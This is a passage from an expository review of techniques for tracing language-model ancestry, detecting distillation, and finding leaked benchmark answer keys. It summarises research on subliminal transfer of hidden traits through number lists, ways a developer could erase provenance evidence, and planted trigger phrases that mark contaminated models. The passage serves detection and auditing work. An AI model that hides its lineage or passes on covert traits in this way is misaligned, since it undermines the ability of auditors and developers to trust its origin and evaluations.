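Zhang and colleagues also ran four other tests that need only a model's written replies, and none found more than 19.4% of the related pairs at the same false-positive rate. Much of this gap came from the prompt format. They gave base models plain text but put most other models' prompts in a chat format, which changes how a model replies. When every model received plain text, a rival test called Model Provenance Testing had a higher AUC than Stemma (0.988 versus 0.965). It compares the next word that two models produce on 5,000 prompts and doesn't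 use errors. Stemma still found more related pairs at a 1% false-positive rate (89.8% versus 81.6%). Other kinds of evidence can therefore also be good for detecting descent, but rare errors seem to be less affected by changes of format and require far fewer questions.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Stemma on suspect models running under different conditions. They told models to answer as a teacher or as Stephen Hawking, asked them to reason step by step, added retrieved documents to the prompt, and changed how randomly the models chose their words. Stemma found 93.5% of the related pairs. This is reassuring for anyone testing a model through a company's website, where such instructions may be hidden. But these changes did not alter the models' weights, so in that respect the task was easier than recognising a model after further training.

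"Related" in these results means that two models' weights have a common origin. Identifying which model's outputs another model learned from is a separate problem. For example, one variant of Mistral 7B, judging by its name, learned from the outputs of a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, but Zhang and colleagues count it as related to Mistral and not to any Qwen model.

### The parallel with manuscripts

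In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues compare their method to textual criticism. A question corresponds to a place in a text, a model to a manuscript, and the model's chosen answer to the reading at that place. Methods that compare how models write are more like the study of handwriting and parchment. Two manuscripts in the same hand may contain different works, and copies of the same work may look very different. Editors give little weight to readings that scribes could easily have produced independently, and Stemma similarly drops mistakes that the background model also makes.

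The requirement that the source be confident also resembles one of Maas's criteria, although this comparison is not in the appendix. Maas wanted errors that a later scribe would be unlikely to correct, and a wrong answer that the source strongly prefers is likely to survive further training.

Stemma tests one pair of models at a time and, despite its name, does not build a family tree. A high score does not show which model came first. Many of the related pairs in the main test are siblings, such as an instruction-tuned model and a programming model that both descend from the same base. Stemma also does not check for errors that one model has and the other lacks, and Maas needed such errors to tell a copy from its source.

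### How many positive results are true

Even with a false-positive rate of 1%, how far to trust a positive result depends on how many of the tested pairs are related. Suppose an investigator tests 10,000 pairs, 100 of which are related. At the rates in the main test, Stemma would find about 88 of the related pairs. It would also flag 1% of the 9,900 unrelated pairs, or 99. Only 88 of the 187 positive results, about 47%, would be correct.

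The same calculation gives very different answers for other starting points.

| Share of tested pairs that are related | Share of positive results that are true |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% |

In the main test, about one pair in eight was related. The share will be much smaller when someone compares every new model with every old one, so that kind of search belongs much nearer the bottom of the table. A case like Llama3-V, in which copied code had already raised suspicion, belongs nearer the top.

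The 1% rate is uncertain. With 672 unrelated pairs, the threshold allowed at most six false positives. Even if the pairs were independent, six false positives would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.3% to 1.9%. If one pair in 100 is related, the share of positive results that are correct could therefore range from 31% to 73%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the 672 pairs come from only 56 models and the threshold was set on the same pairs.

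An average false positive rate can also be lower than the rate among the pairs most likely to cause a dispute. Three of the seven groups are Qwen models, which have similar designs and training, but Zhang and colleagues treat models from different groups as unrelated. Pairs from different Qwen groups make up 96 of the unrelated pairs. If all six false positives were among them, the rate for models from the same developer would be about 6%.

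These calculations give every positive result the same weight, but a score of 95% of the source's rare mistakes repeated is stronger evidence of descent than a score that barely reaches the threshold. An investigator with enough known pairs could estimate a separate likelihood ratio for each range of scores.

### Where the test may fail

The main test used only open models with 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters. The strongest current models are much more capable, so any method based on errors would have fewer mistakes to use. A source that answers 60% of the 3,000 candidate questions correctly leaves 1,200 mistakes to choose from, while one that answers 95% correctly leaves 150, many of which may be errors in the answer key rather than the model's. Zhang and colleagues got noticeably worse results when they started with only 1,000 questions, so testing a strong model would probably require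 a larger or harder set.

Using multiple-choice questions also limits which models can be tested, because some weak models cannot reliably answer them in the required format. Zhang and colleagues suggest that other tasks with a limited set of outcomes could replace these questions.

The test also assumes that nobody is trying to evade it. Its questions come from a public benchmark, so a developer who wanted to hide a model's origin could train it on the correct answers, which would remove the mistakes it inherited. A developer who trained on the benchmark only to raise the model's score would erase the same evidence by accident. Zhang and colleagues recommend drawing questions from several datasets or writing private ones.

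They also warn against using a Stemma score as the only basis for accusing or taking action against a developer. A false claim could do legal and reputational harm, so they say investigators should also consider licences, development records and other technical evidence.

### Testing many candidates at once

An investigator often has a suspect and a long list of possible sources. Testing each source separately makes a false accusation more likely as the list grows. With 100 unrelated candidates and a 1% false-positive rate per test, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 63% if the results were independent.

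In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) therefore compare the candidates with one another. They give the suspect and all the candidates the same prompts, usually about 100,000 unfinished sentences, and measure how much each candidate's next word differs from the suspect's. They then test statistically whether the closest candidate is closer than expected if all the candidates were equally similar to the suspect. To simulate that case, they shuffle the distances among the candidates separately for each prompt, and repeat this 1,000 times.

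If the closest candidate stands out, the procedure moves it to a list of probable ancestors and tests the remaining candidates again. It stops when no candidate stands out. The list can therefore be empty, or it can contain several ancestors, which suits merged models and long chains of fine-tuning.

Qiu and colleagues prove that, as the number of prompts grows, the list has at least a chosen probability, such as 95%, of including every true ancestor among the candidates. They do not guarantee that the list will contain only true ancestors, so it could also include an unrelated model.

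The proof assumes that the prompts are drawn independently, and it makes two technical assumptions about how the distances vary. More questionably, it defines the true ancestors as the candidates with the smallest average distance from the suspect. An unrelated model that happened to be closest would count as an ancestor under that definition. A grandparent might be excluded, because Qiu and colleagues found that models resemble their parents more than their grandparents. The proof therefore guarantees finding the closest models, which are the ancestors only if the distance measure works as intended.

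A second theorem proves that the probability of the list exactly matching the true ancestors approaches 1 as prompts are added. The theorem assumes that every true ancestor is closer to the suspect than every unrelated candidate by some minimum margin. Detecting a margin half as large takes about four times as many prompts.

The method did well on a collection of 455 models with up to about 3 billion parameters. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the list it returned included both 96% of the time and contained 2.1 models on average. When there was only one ancestor to find, performance declined somewhat as the number of candidates grew. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to models that resemble the true ancestor but aren't ancestors themselves, such as others from the same family.

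The method can use other measures of similarity, but Stemma's would not fit without changes because Stemma chooses different questions for each source. Qiu and colleagues need every candidate to answer the same questions so that they can shuffle the results.

They also propose using the first test in a developer's defence. If no candidate stands out, they treat that as evidence that the suspect does not descend from any of them. Their score for this, which ranges from 0 to 1, averaged above 0.85 when no candidate was an ancestor and was close to zero when one was. But the test only measures whether one candidate is closer to the suspect than the rest. If every candidate descended from the same checkpoint as the suspect, they might all be equally close to the suspect, and the score would wrongly support the developer's claim of independence.

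## Telling shared training data from distillation

Stemma and similar tests check whether models' weights have a common origin. But two models with separate weights can resemble each other, either because their developers used the same training text or because one model was trained on the other's outputs. The difference matters in a dispute because companies routinely train on the same public web pages, while training on a competitor's outputs may break its terms of service.

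### Models trained on the same text

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, compared 32 open models by giving each of them 250 short unfinished sentences, such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is". For each sentence, they listed the 20 tokens to which the model gave the highest probability just before its final output. They then compared the lists of two models:

overlap = tokens on both lists / tokens on either list

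If two 20-token lists have ten tokens in common, they contain 30 different tokens in total, so the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33. Competent models usually agree on the right answer, so the measure depends mostly on the other 19 tokens in each list.

Some common words appear on many lists regardless of the sentence. To correct for this, Wu and colleagues also compared one model's list for one sentence with the other model's list for a different sentence, and subtracted that overlap from the overlap for matching sentences.

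| Relationship between the two models | Pairs | Average overlap | Corrected overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same training data, separate weights | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| One fine-tuned from the other | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Same family, different sizes | 36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Same developer, successive generations | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The pairs in the top row are all Pythia models, research models of different sizes that their developer trained on the same text in the same order. An overlap of 0.48 means that the two models in a pair share about 13 of their 20 tokens, compared with about seven for models with no documented relationship.

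Training on the same data therefore made models at least as similar as inheriting weights did. However, the two highest averages come from three pairs each, and the fine-tuned pairs range from 0.29 to 0.57. Another pair with common weights, a large Qwen model and its instruction-tuned version, reached 0.81. Two models with an overlap of 0.5 could have common weights or only common data.

The Pythia models also have the same developer and design, which might explain their resemblance. Wu and colleagues therefore added models that other teams had trained on the same collection of text, the Pile. At the final output, the Pythia models had a corrected overlap of 0.43 with one another. They had the same overlap with GPT-NeoX-20B, from a separate project at the same organisation, and with RWKV, which has a fundamentally different architecture. Their overlap with models from the company Cerebras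 was 0.35, perhaps because the Cerebras tokenizer splits words differently and some equivalent continuations do not match. Pairs with no documented relationship scored 0.15.

Models also become more alike as they improve, but that cannot explain all the resemblance. After less than 1% of their training, two Pythia models already had a corrected overlap of 0.25. At that point the right answer was among the top 20 tokens for only 2% of the sentences that had a clear answer. The models had presumably learned which words tend to follow which in the Pile, but very few facts.

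Wu and colleagues also tested whether the overlap could identify the exact checkpoint a model was trained from. They used five models that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen and Llama checkpoints on replies from its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. For each of the five, they ranked 33 other models by overlap. The true starting checkpoint came first once and second four times, usually behind a close relative.

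They therefore recommend the method for narrowing down candidates, not as proof of a model's history. They argue that if two histories can produce the same outputs, no score calculated from outputs can tell those histories apart. That is true by definition, but their example does not show two histories producing the same outputs. OpenAI's GPT-2 XL and Meta's OPT-6.7B, trained separately on overlapping web text, have an overlap of 0.40, about the average for the fine-tuned pairs, but pairs with equal scores can still have different outputs. The example shows only that this score cannot distinguish common data from common weights. Better-chosen questions might still do so.

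Another of their experiments suggests a different solution, which is to compare a model before and after distillation. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a close relative of R1, the same questions and checked how often 13 other models gave the same first token. Two Qwen models trained on R1's replies agreed with DeepSeek-V3 85% of the time, but Qwen3-14B, which has no documented connection with R1, agreed 86% of the time. The before-and-after comparison was more informative. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on 69% of questions, and the version trained on R1's replies agreed on 79%.

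### Using an earlier checkpoint to find the teacher

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, built a method on this kind of before-and-after comparison. They collect replies from several candidate teachers and measure how much better the student predicts each reply than an earlier checkpoint of the student does. They call the earlier checkpoint the reference model. For a prompt *x* and a candidate's reply *y*,

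score = −(ℓ_S(*x*, *y*) − ℓ_R(*x*, *y*))

Here ℓ_S is the student's average loss per token on the reply, and ℓ_R is the reference model's. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so less likely tokens have higher losses. A positive score means the student predicts the reply better than the reference model does. The candidate with the highest average score is the most likely teacher.

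Suppose the student's average loss is 0.9 on candidate A's replies and 0.5 on candidate B's, while the reference model's losses are 1.2 and 0.6. Subtracting the student's loss from the reference model's gives A a score of 0.3 and B a score of 0.1, so A is more likely to be the teacher. The student's loss is lower on B's replies, but those were already easy to predict before the suspected distillation. A score of 0.3 means that the student gives each token, on average, about 1.35 times the probability that the reference model gives it.

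The subtraction removes whatever the student and the reference model have in common, including the effects of web text that both learned from. This separates distillation from shared training data, but only for data that the developer used before the earlier checkpoint. If the developer later added web pages on which people had posted candidate A's replies, A's score would rise even though nobody had deliberately distilled from A.

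To test the method, Rawat and colleagues trained 24 students, one for each combination of four small models, three teachers and two sets of prompts, mostly about mathematics. They kept the 19 students that had improved on two mathematics tests. The candidate teachers were the three actual teachers and Google's Gemma 3 27B, which had not taught any of the students. When testing the method, they gave each student the set of prompts it had not been trained on, so the method could not simply detect memorised replies.

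The table shows how many students each method matched with the right teacher.

| Method | Taught by Llama 3.3 70B | Taught by Qwen3-8B | Taught by GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's likelihood alone | 2 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Similarity in meaning | 7 of 7 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Likelihood compared with the earlier checkpoint | 7 of 7 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Raw likelihood favours whichever candidate writes the most predictable text, and it was right for two of the 19 students, when guessing would have been right for about five. The comparison with an earlier checkpoint was right every time, and it could identify the teacher after a student had trained on only 32 replies. It also identified R1 from ten candidates for all seven of the publicly released R1 students in the main test, although Rawat and colleagues did not know exactly how the students' developers had trained them.

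The method depends heavily on the choice of reference model. For students built on Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, it always identified GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher when the reference was that same model before distillation. It never did so when the reference was the version from before instruction tuning. In that case, the difference between student and reference included the effects of instruction tuning as well as those of distillation.

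The method also worked less well when the teacher had unusual instructions. Rawat and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write its solutions in a special format and trained four students on them. The method identified Llama as the teacher of only two. It identified Llama for a third student when the researchers showed each candidate teacher some of the student's replies as examples of the style to follow.

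A more serious limitation is that many companies hide their models' full reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, the method failed to identify R1 as the teacher of any of its students. The method also requires the probabilities that the suspected student assigns to text it did not write, which are easy to get from an open model but seldom available for a closed one.

### When the true teacher is not on the list

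For each prompt, Rawat and colleagues check whether the true teacher has the highest score of the four candidates, which would happen a quarter of the time if the ranks were random. The p-values for the true teachers range from about 10⁻⁷¹ to 10⁻¹²¹. The smallest is what one would get if the true teacher came first on all 200 prompts, since (1/4)²⁰⁰ is about 4 × 10⁻¹²¹.

These figures rule out random ranking, which is not a serious rival explanation. A candidate could also come first on nearly every prompt merely because it wrote more like the student than the other three did. The method picked the right teacher for all 19 students, whose teachers were known, and this is the evidence that it works.

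In a real dispute, the true teacher may not be among the candidates, but one of them will still score highest. Rawat and colleagues therefore use a stricter test to decide whether to name a teacher at all. They require the margin between the two highest average scores to be significantly larger than a threshold set on known cases, and they correct the p-value for having picked the best of several candidates. The margin must pass this test on both sets of prompts, with the same candidate first each time.

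They ran this test on every student twice, once with the true teacher among the candidates and once without it. With a threshold set using other students of the same teachers, the test identified the true teacher for 13 of the 19 students, and it never picked a wrong teacher when the true one was absent. All six misses were among the seven students of Llama 3.3 70B, which does not write out long reasoning.

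The test did worse when the known cases included no students of the teacher in question. It still found the right teacher for 13 of the 19 students, but it named a wrong teacher for five of the 19 when the right one was removed from the list. A positive result was therefore only 2.6 times as likely with the true teacher on the list as without it. The size of the margin depends much more on the teacher than on the student, so a threshold that suits one teacher may be far too low or too high for another. The best single threshold for the 19 students was right in only 15 of 28 cases involving the real-world models, little better than chance.

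All the models in these tests were distilled from a teacher model, so the results don't show how often the test would falsely detect distillation when a developer had trained a model further without using anyone else's outputs.

### Unusual characters from o1 and o3

OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 use an unusual number of Unicode characters outside ASCII, the basic set of 128 letters, digits and symbols. One example is the bullet "•". Rawat and colleagues tested whether o1's students also do this. They made a second version of each o1 reply, replacing every non-ASCII character with a plain-text code, so that "•" became "\u2022". They then measured how much this replacement raised a model's loss relative to its reference model.

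Four student models that Rawat and colleagues had trained on o1's replies showed increases of 0.057 to 0.073. The change was close to zero or negative for most of the nine comparison models, which Meta and Google had presumably not trained on o1's outputs. But three Gemma 3 models also had statistically significant increases, the largest being 0.037. A significant increase alone is therefore not enough to identify a student of o1, and Rawat and colleagues treat the characters as a clue to consider alongside other evidence.

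### QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues also applied their methods to three cases in which the teacher, if there was one, is unknown. They describe these results as preliminary. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which partly funded the study and has accused DeepSeek of distilling American models.

The evidence is strongest for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba released in March 2025. The reference was QwQ-32B-Preview, from November 2024, and R1 came out between the two. R1 had the highest score on both sets of prompts, well ahead of the next candidate. Because the reference already wrote out its reasoning, a general shift to long reasoning cannot easily explain the result. Alibaba may have trained QwQ-32B on R1's replies, on web pages or public datasets that contained them, or on the outputs of another model that had learned from R1. A teacher that was not among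 the candidates could also produce the same result if it wrote like R1.

For DeepSeek-R1 itself, o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview scored near the top. The Unicode test gave an increase of 0.937, about 13 times the largest increase among the known students of o1. The evidence may not be 13 times as strong, because the reference was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a much smaller and older model, whereas the comparison models had references from the same or the previous generation. R1 may predict unusual characters better than its reference simply because it is a far better model and has seen more text that contains them. Running the test on other modern models with equally old references would show how large the increase is without distillation.

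GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B, two open models from OpenAI, have no suitable earlier checkpoint, so Rawat and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, as the reference. R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked as the closest matches, and o1 ranked low. This ranking does not establish that OpenAI distilled its models from these Chinese ones, because OpenAI could have trained GPT-OSS on o1's hidden reasoning, which outsiders cannot include in the comparison. If R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview had learned from o1, they might be the closest matches that outsiders could find. The Unicode increase for GPT-OSS-120B was 0.83 with GPT-2 XL as the reference but 0.32 with GPT-OSS-20B, so much of it depends on the choice of reference.

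### Evidence from wording instead of mistakes

Rawat and colleagues' method detects a preference for a teacher's wording, whether or not what the teacher wrote was correct. It usually doesn't score R1's final answers at all. They cut every reply off after 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, and R1's replies averaged more than 3,500 words on one set of prompts and 5,000 on the other, so most of the text they scored must have come from R1's reasoning before the answer.

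Wording gives an investigator far more evidence than errors do. A strong model may make too few mistakes for a test like Stemma, but every reply contains hundreds of choices of words and punctuation. The investigator also needs no answer key and can use almost any prompts. When Rawat and colleagues replaced the mathematical prompts with programming ones, the results were almost as good.

Wording is also easier to change than a mistaken belief, and easier to acquire without distillation. Llama 3.3 70B used numbered "Step" headings in its solutions in all 200 replies that Rawat and colleagues examined, but a different instruction can remove such habits. A model can also pick up a rival's phrases by training on web pages that quote them. Because the true date of an event is known, an investigator can judge how hard it would be to arrive independently at a particular false one. A turn of phrase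 has no correct version to compare it with, so the investigator can estimate how often it would be shared by chance only by comparing other models.

Errors and wording may also point to different sources. If one model solves a set of problems and another rewrites the solutions before a student learns from them, the student could inherit the first model's mistakes and the second model's style. Rawat and colleagues do not know which of the two their method would identify. Stemma-like questions about the mistakes might identify the model that solved the problems, so a disagreement between the two tests could be a sign that the student learned from more than one model.

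### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also inherit a trait from replies that have no apparent connection with it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They told a teacher that it loved a particular animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. After removing everything except correctly formatted numbers, they trained a student on 10,000 of the lists and asked for its favourite animal. They trained a control student on numbers from a teacher that had not been told it loved an animal.

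The effect can be very large. In a test with politicians instead of animals, a Qwen student gave Donald Trump's name in about 78% of its replies, compared with 0.06% for the control. Yet a simple classifier could barely distinguish the teacher's numbers from the control numbers. The effect also varies widely. Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favored those animals, and Ministral 8B showed almost no effect.

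Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the models' shared starting point. If teacher and student begin with the same weights, training the student on any of the teacher's outputs tends to move its weights towards the teacher's, which can also pass on traits unrelated to those outputs. They found no such transfer between models that had started from different weights. If that were a strict rule, subliminal learning between two models would show that they had started from the same checkpoint.

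Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that it is only a tendency. They trained thousands of small students on number lists under many different settings and counted how many had a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any control student. The table gives their results for Pythia models and for pairs of one Pythia model and one OLMo model, which is from a different family. The last column shows the rise in the probability of naming the animal, counting only students that beat every control.

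| Teacher's and student's starting models | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

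Transfer between different models occurred but was usually weak. Sharing a starting model with the teacher no longer helped when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of its written output. Companies seldom reveal those probabilities for closed models, so the number lists are closer to what a competitor could use.

A strong preference passed on through number lists therefore suggests a common starting model, but its absence is only weak evidence against one. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on the prompt. In one test, a Qwen student named the wolf in 50.4% of replies when it received the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9% when that prompt was left empty. The effect also disappeared when they adjusted all of a model's weights (full fine-tuning) instead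 of using LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on. Tang and colleagues did observe the effect after full fine-tuning, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation.

Ordinary language can carry hidden traits too. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that student models acquired animal preferences from a teacher model's faithful paraphrases of unrelated text, although the effect was strong for only two of the five animals.

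These experiments concern preferences, and it is unclear whether factual mistakes can spread in the same way. If they can, a student could share a teacher's wrong answer even though none of its training examples mentioned the subject. Failing to find the mistake in the training data would then not rule out distillation.

### The accusations of 2026

When AI companies accused rivals of distillation in 2026, the most detailed public evidence came from usage logs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic traced the accounts through IP addresses, request details and similar records, and did not cite a comparison of the resulting models' outputs. Such logs can show who collected the replies, but not how much a released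 model learned from them. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, OpenAI's president said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained it on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American accusations, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. In September OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, but *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) does not describe the evidence.

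## Wrong answer keys as signs of leaked test questions

A model can also learn its answers from the benchmark itself, if its training data included the questions and answer key. Where the key is wrong, a capable model that has never seen it should give the correct answer and lose the mark, as nearly all of Bradley's models did on the disputed questions. Models whose answers match the key on mis-keyed questions are therefore the ones to investigate.

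### Two audits

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, checked the answer key of Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU). Fourteen experts examined 100 questions from each of its 57 subjects and published the results as MMLU-Redux. They estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty, but most of the faults, such as unclear wording or two correct options, are of little use for detecting a leak. The key marks a wrong option when another is correct in only an estimated 1.42% of questions, or about 200 of the 14,042. Virology and college chemistry account for 54 of the 107 wrong keys in the sample.

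Wrong keys are even rarer in GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Before GSM8K-Platinum, a corrected version of the test, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) audited 300 of its questions in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They removed 26 as badly written and corrected the answer to one. Their introduction gives an error rate of 5%, but 27 out of 300 is 9%. One of the removed questions mentions ten cattle stalls and then refers to "the twenty stalls". The answer is 192 or 176, depending on which number is right, so a model could easily match the key by luck.

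Neither audit reports how often models chose the answer that a wrong key marked as correct. Gema and colleagues came closest, by comparing models' scores on faulty and sound questions. Scores were usually lower on the faulty questions, but in professional law and formal logic they were similar or higher, which Gema and colleagues took as possible evidence of memorisation. However, of the 31 faulty questions sampled from those two subjects, 20 had more than one correct option and only three had a wrong key. This weakens the evidence, because a model can match the key on those 20 without having memorised it, by choosing the correct option that the key names.

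### How often models repeat a wrong key

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, measured agreement with wrong keys on other benchmarks. They collected the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 items and assumed that a model of ability θ matches the key with probability

*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here *b* is the item's difficulty, *a* is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and *c* and *d* are the rates at which extremely weak and extremely strong models match the key. If the key is right, *d* should be close to 1. Land and Bikel fitted the curve to each item twice, once with *d* fixed at 1 and once at 0. They flagged the item if 0 fitted better, which suggests that better models agree with the key less.

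This flagged 874 items. GPT-5.4 reviewed the 200 most suspicious, taking into account assessments from several strong models, and judged that 95% had a wrong key, excluding items with no clear best answer. All but 32 of the 874 came from preference benchmarks, where the task is to pick the best of several replies. These benchmarks are used to test reward models, which score replies during the training of other models. One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the flagged keys on 78% of the preference items, compared with 38% for other reward models.

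Land and Bikel call this a reason to investigate, not proof of a leak. Skywork trained the model on 40 million pairs of replies from public datasets, which may overlap with the benchmarks, but it has not released the data. Skywork may also have tuned the model to do well on these benchmarks. Or the model may have learned the same preference that produced the wrong answer keys. Some items in one benchmark mark a short reply as better than a detailed one, and a model that simply prefers short replies would repeat many of the errors.

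Models with no known access to a test's answer key can differ greatly in how often they match its mistakes. For *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) had three lexicographers review a test in which a model chooses the dictionary meaning of a word in a sentence. They changed 211 answers in the key. The table shows how many of the old and new answers each of four systems had given.

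| System | Matched the old answer | Matched the corrected answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 190 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 | 177 |
| ConSeC | 79 | 113 |
| BEM | 79 | 95 |

GPT-5.5 repeated about 2% of the mistakes, while ConSeC and BEM, two older specialised systems, repeated 37%. Their developers trained them on SemCor, a different collection of labelled text. Philippov and colleagues found that SemCor's labels too often give a word the first meaning in the dictionary. If the test's annotators had the same habit, the older systems could have learned it from SemCor and repeated the test's mistakes without seeing the test. The older systems are also less accurate in general.

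The figure for GPT-5.5 is probably too low. The lexicographers reviewed items that a panel of models had flagged as suspicious, so they would have missed many wrong answers that the models agreed with. The GSM8K audit would also have missed any wrong answer that every model had memorised, because Vendrow and colleagues inspected a question only if at least one model disagreed with the key.

### What twenty matches would prove

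Suppose an auditor finds 50 mis-keyed items. Clean models, which have not seen the key, give its wrong answer 10% of the time, so a clean model would match the key on five of the items on average. A suspect model matches it on 20. If the items are independent, the chance that a clean model would match on 20 or more is about one in 42 million.

The likelihood ratio also depends on how reliably a model reproduces a leaked key. If it would repeat half the wrong answers, each of the 20 matches multiplies the ratio by 5 (0.5 ÷ 0.1) and each of the 30 mismatches multiplies it by 0.56 (0.5 ÷ 0.9), giving a ratio of about 2 million in favour of a leak. The ratio would be much lower if clean models made these mistakes more often.

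| Rate among clean models | Matches expected from a clean model | Likelihood ratio for 20 matches |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 2,100,000 |
| 20% | 10 | 68 |
| 30% | 15 | 1.1 |
| 37% | 18.5 | 0.4 |

If the rate is 37%, as it is for ConSeC and BEM, an uncontaminated model is slightly more likely to produce 20 matches than a model that has memorized half the answer key. The auditor should therefore estimate the rate from models about as capable as the suspected one.

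An average can also hide large differences between items. Clean models would match at an average rate of 10% if they matched 40% of the time on ten items and 2.5% of the time on 40 others. A match on one of the ten would then multiply the ratio by only 1.25, while a match on one of the 40 would multiply it by 20.

### The same mistake from another source

One rival explanation is that the model and the key's author made the same natural mistake. Vendrow and colleagues give an example from another set of arithmetic problems. Somebody has 14 bags of cookies and 28 cookies in total, and the question is how many bags there are. The correct answer, 14, is in the question, but the key gives 2, which is 28 divided by 14. A model that tends to calculate even when no calculation is needed could make the same mistake without having seen the key.

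The other explanation is that both relied on the same mistaken web page. Knowing where the error arose helps test this. Gema and colleagues found college chemistry questions for which MMLU's answer differs from the one in the original source. This suggests that the mistake arose while people were assembling the benchmark, so a model that had read only the original should give the right answer. By contrast, many of the wrong answers in formal logic belong to questions from a publisher's website, and they could not establish what caused these errors. If the website has the same mistakes, a model could have learned them there.

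A model with web search can also look up the answer key during the test, even if nothing leaked into its training data. *BenchMarker* (2026) describes a check that searches the web for each question together with its answer. The check counts a page only if the question itself appears there, because a page that contains only the relevant fact is an ordinary source of knowledge.

### Errors that pass from one benchmark to another

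Benchmark builders often reuse older questions, including their mistakes. Gema and colleagues found that errors from MMLU persist in its successor, MMLU-Pro. Land and Bikel traced errors from MMLU-Pro and GSM8K into later benchmarks, sometimes through many generated variants of one question. Errors passed between benchmarks complicate the search for leaks, because a model that repeats a wrong answer from the newer benchmark may have learned it from the older one. Repeated errors on ten variants of one bad question also count as only one piece of evidence.

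Translations can inherit errors from the original and add new ones. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats the two separately. In one Danish version of a GSM8K problem, a boy lives 3 km from school instead of 2 miles, so the translated problem no longer matches the original.

Such a slip can expose a leak of the English version. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) discusses a problem in which a glass costs $5 but every second glass costs 60% of that. The German translation applies the discount to every glass after the first. Sixteen glasses would cost $64 under the English rule and $50 under the German one. A model that answers $64 to the German version may have memorized the English problem, or it may have guessed what the translator meant.

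### Errors planted on purpose

An investigator who relies on accidental errors in an answer key has to estimate how often models that weren't trained on the test would repeat them. A benchmark's creator can avoid the need for this estimate by choosing some of the answers at random before publishing the test.

Takashi Ishida and colleagues proposed one way of doing this in 2025. They write questions with several valid answers and record only one, chosen at random, as correct. For example, a question could ask the model to solve a sum and then add either 0 or 1 to the result. Even a perfect model that hasn't seen the answer key would match it only half the time on average. On 1,000 such questions, its chance of scoring 60% or more is about one in seven billion. On 100 questions it is nearly 3%, so the test has to be fairly long.

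A weaker model could benefit from a leak and still score below the limit. Suppose a model can solve 70% of the problems and has memorised the key for 200 of the 1,000 questions. It would match the key on all 200 and on about 280 of the other 800, for a score of 48%. The creator could detect the leak by counting only the questions to which the model gave a valid answer. The model would match the key on about 480 of these 760 or so questions, while a model that had not seen the key would match on about 380, a difference of about seven standard deviations.

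Tests sometimes include an impossible question by accident. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes 47 test cases about contracts, one of which required an AI agent to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal legal violation. No honest reading of the contract leads to that answer, so a perfect score on all 47 cases is a warning sign.

*DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) plants answers that are usually false, to mark models trained on them much as Vlacq's misprints accidentally marked later tables. The test's creators add an odd phrase, such as "Trust your intuition-select one!", to some of the published questions. For each phrase, they draw one option at random and record it as the correct answer to every question containing that phrase. A model trained on the published test learns to choose that option when it sees the phrase. The creators then ask the model these questions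 and count the phrases for which its most common answer is the planted one.

For a clean model, each phrase succeeds with probability 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of options. With *B* phrases, the chance of at least *t* successes is

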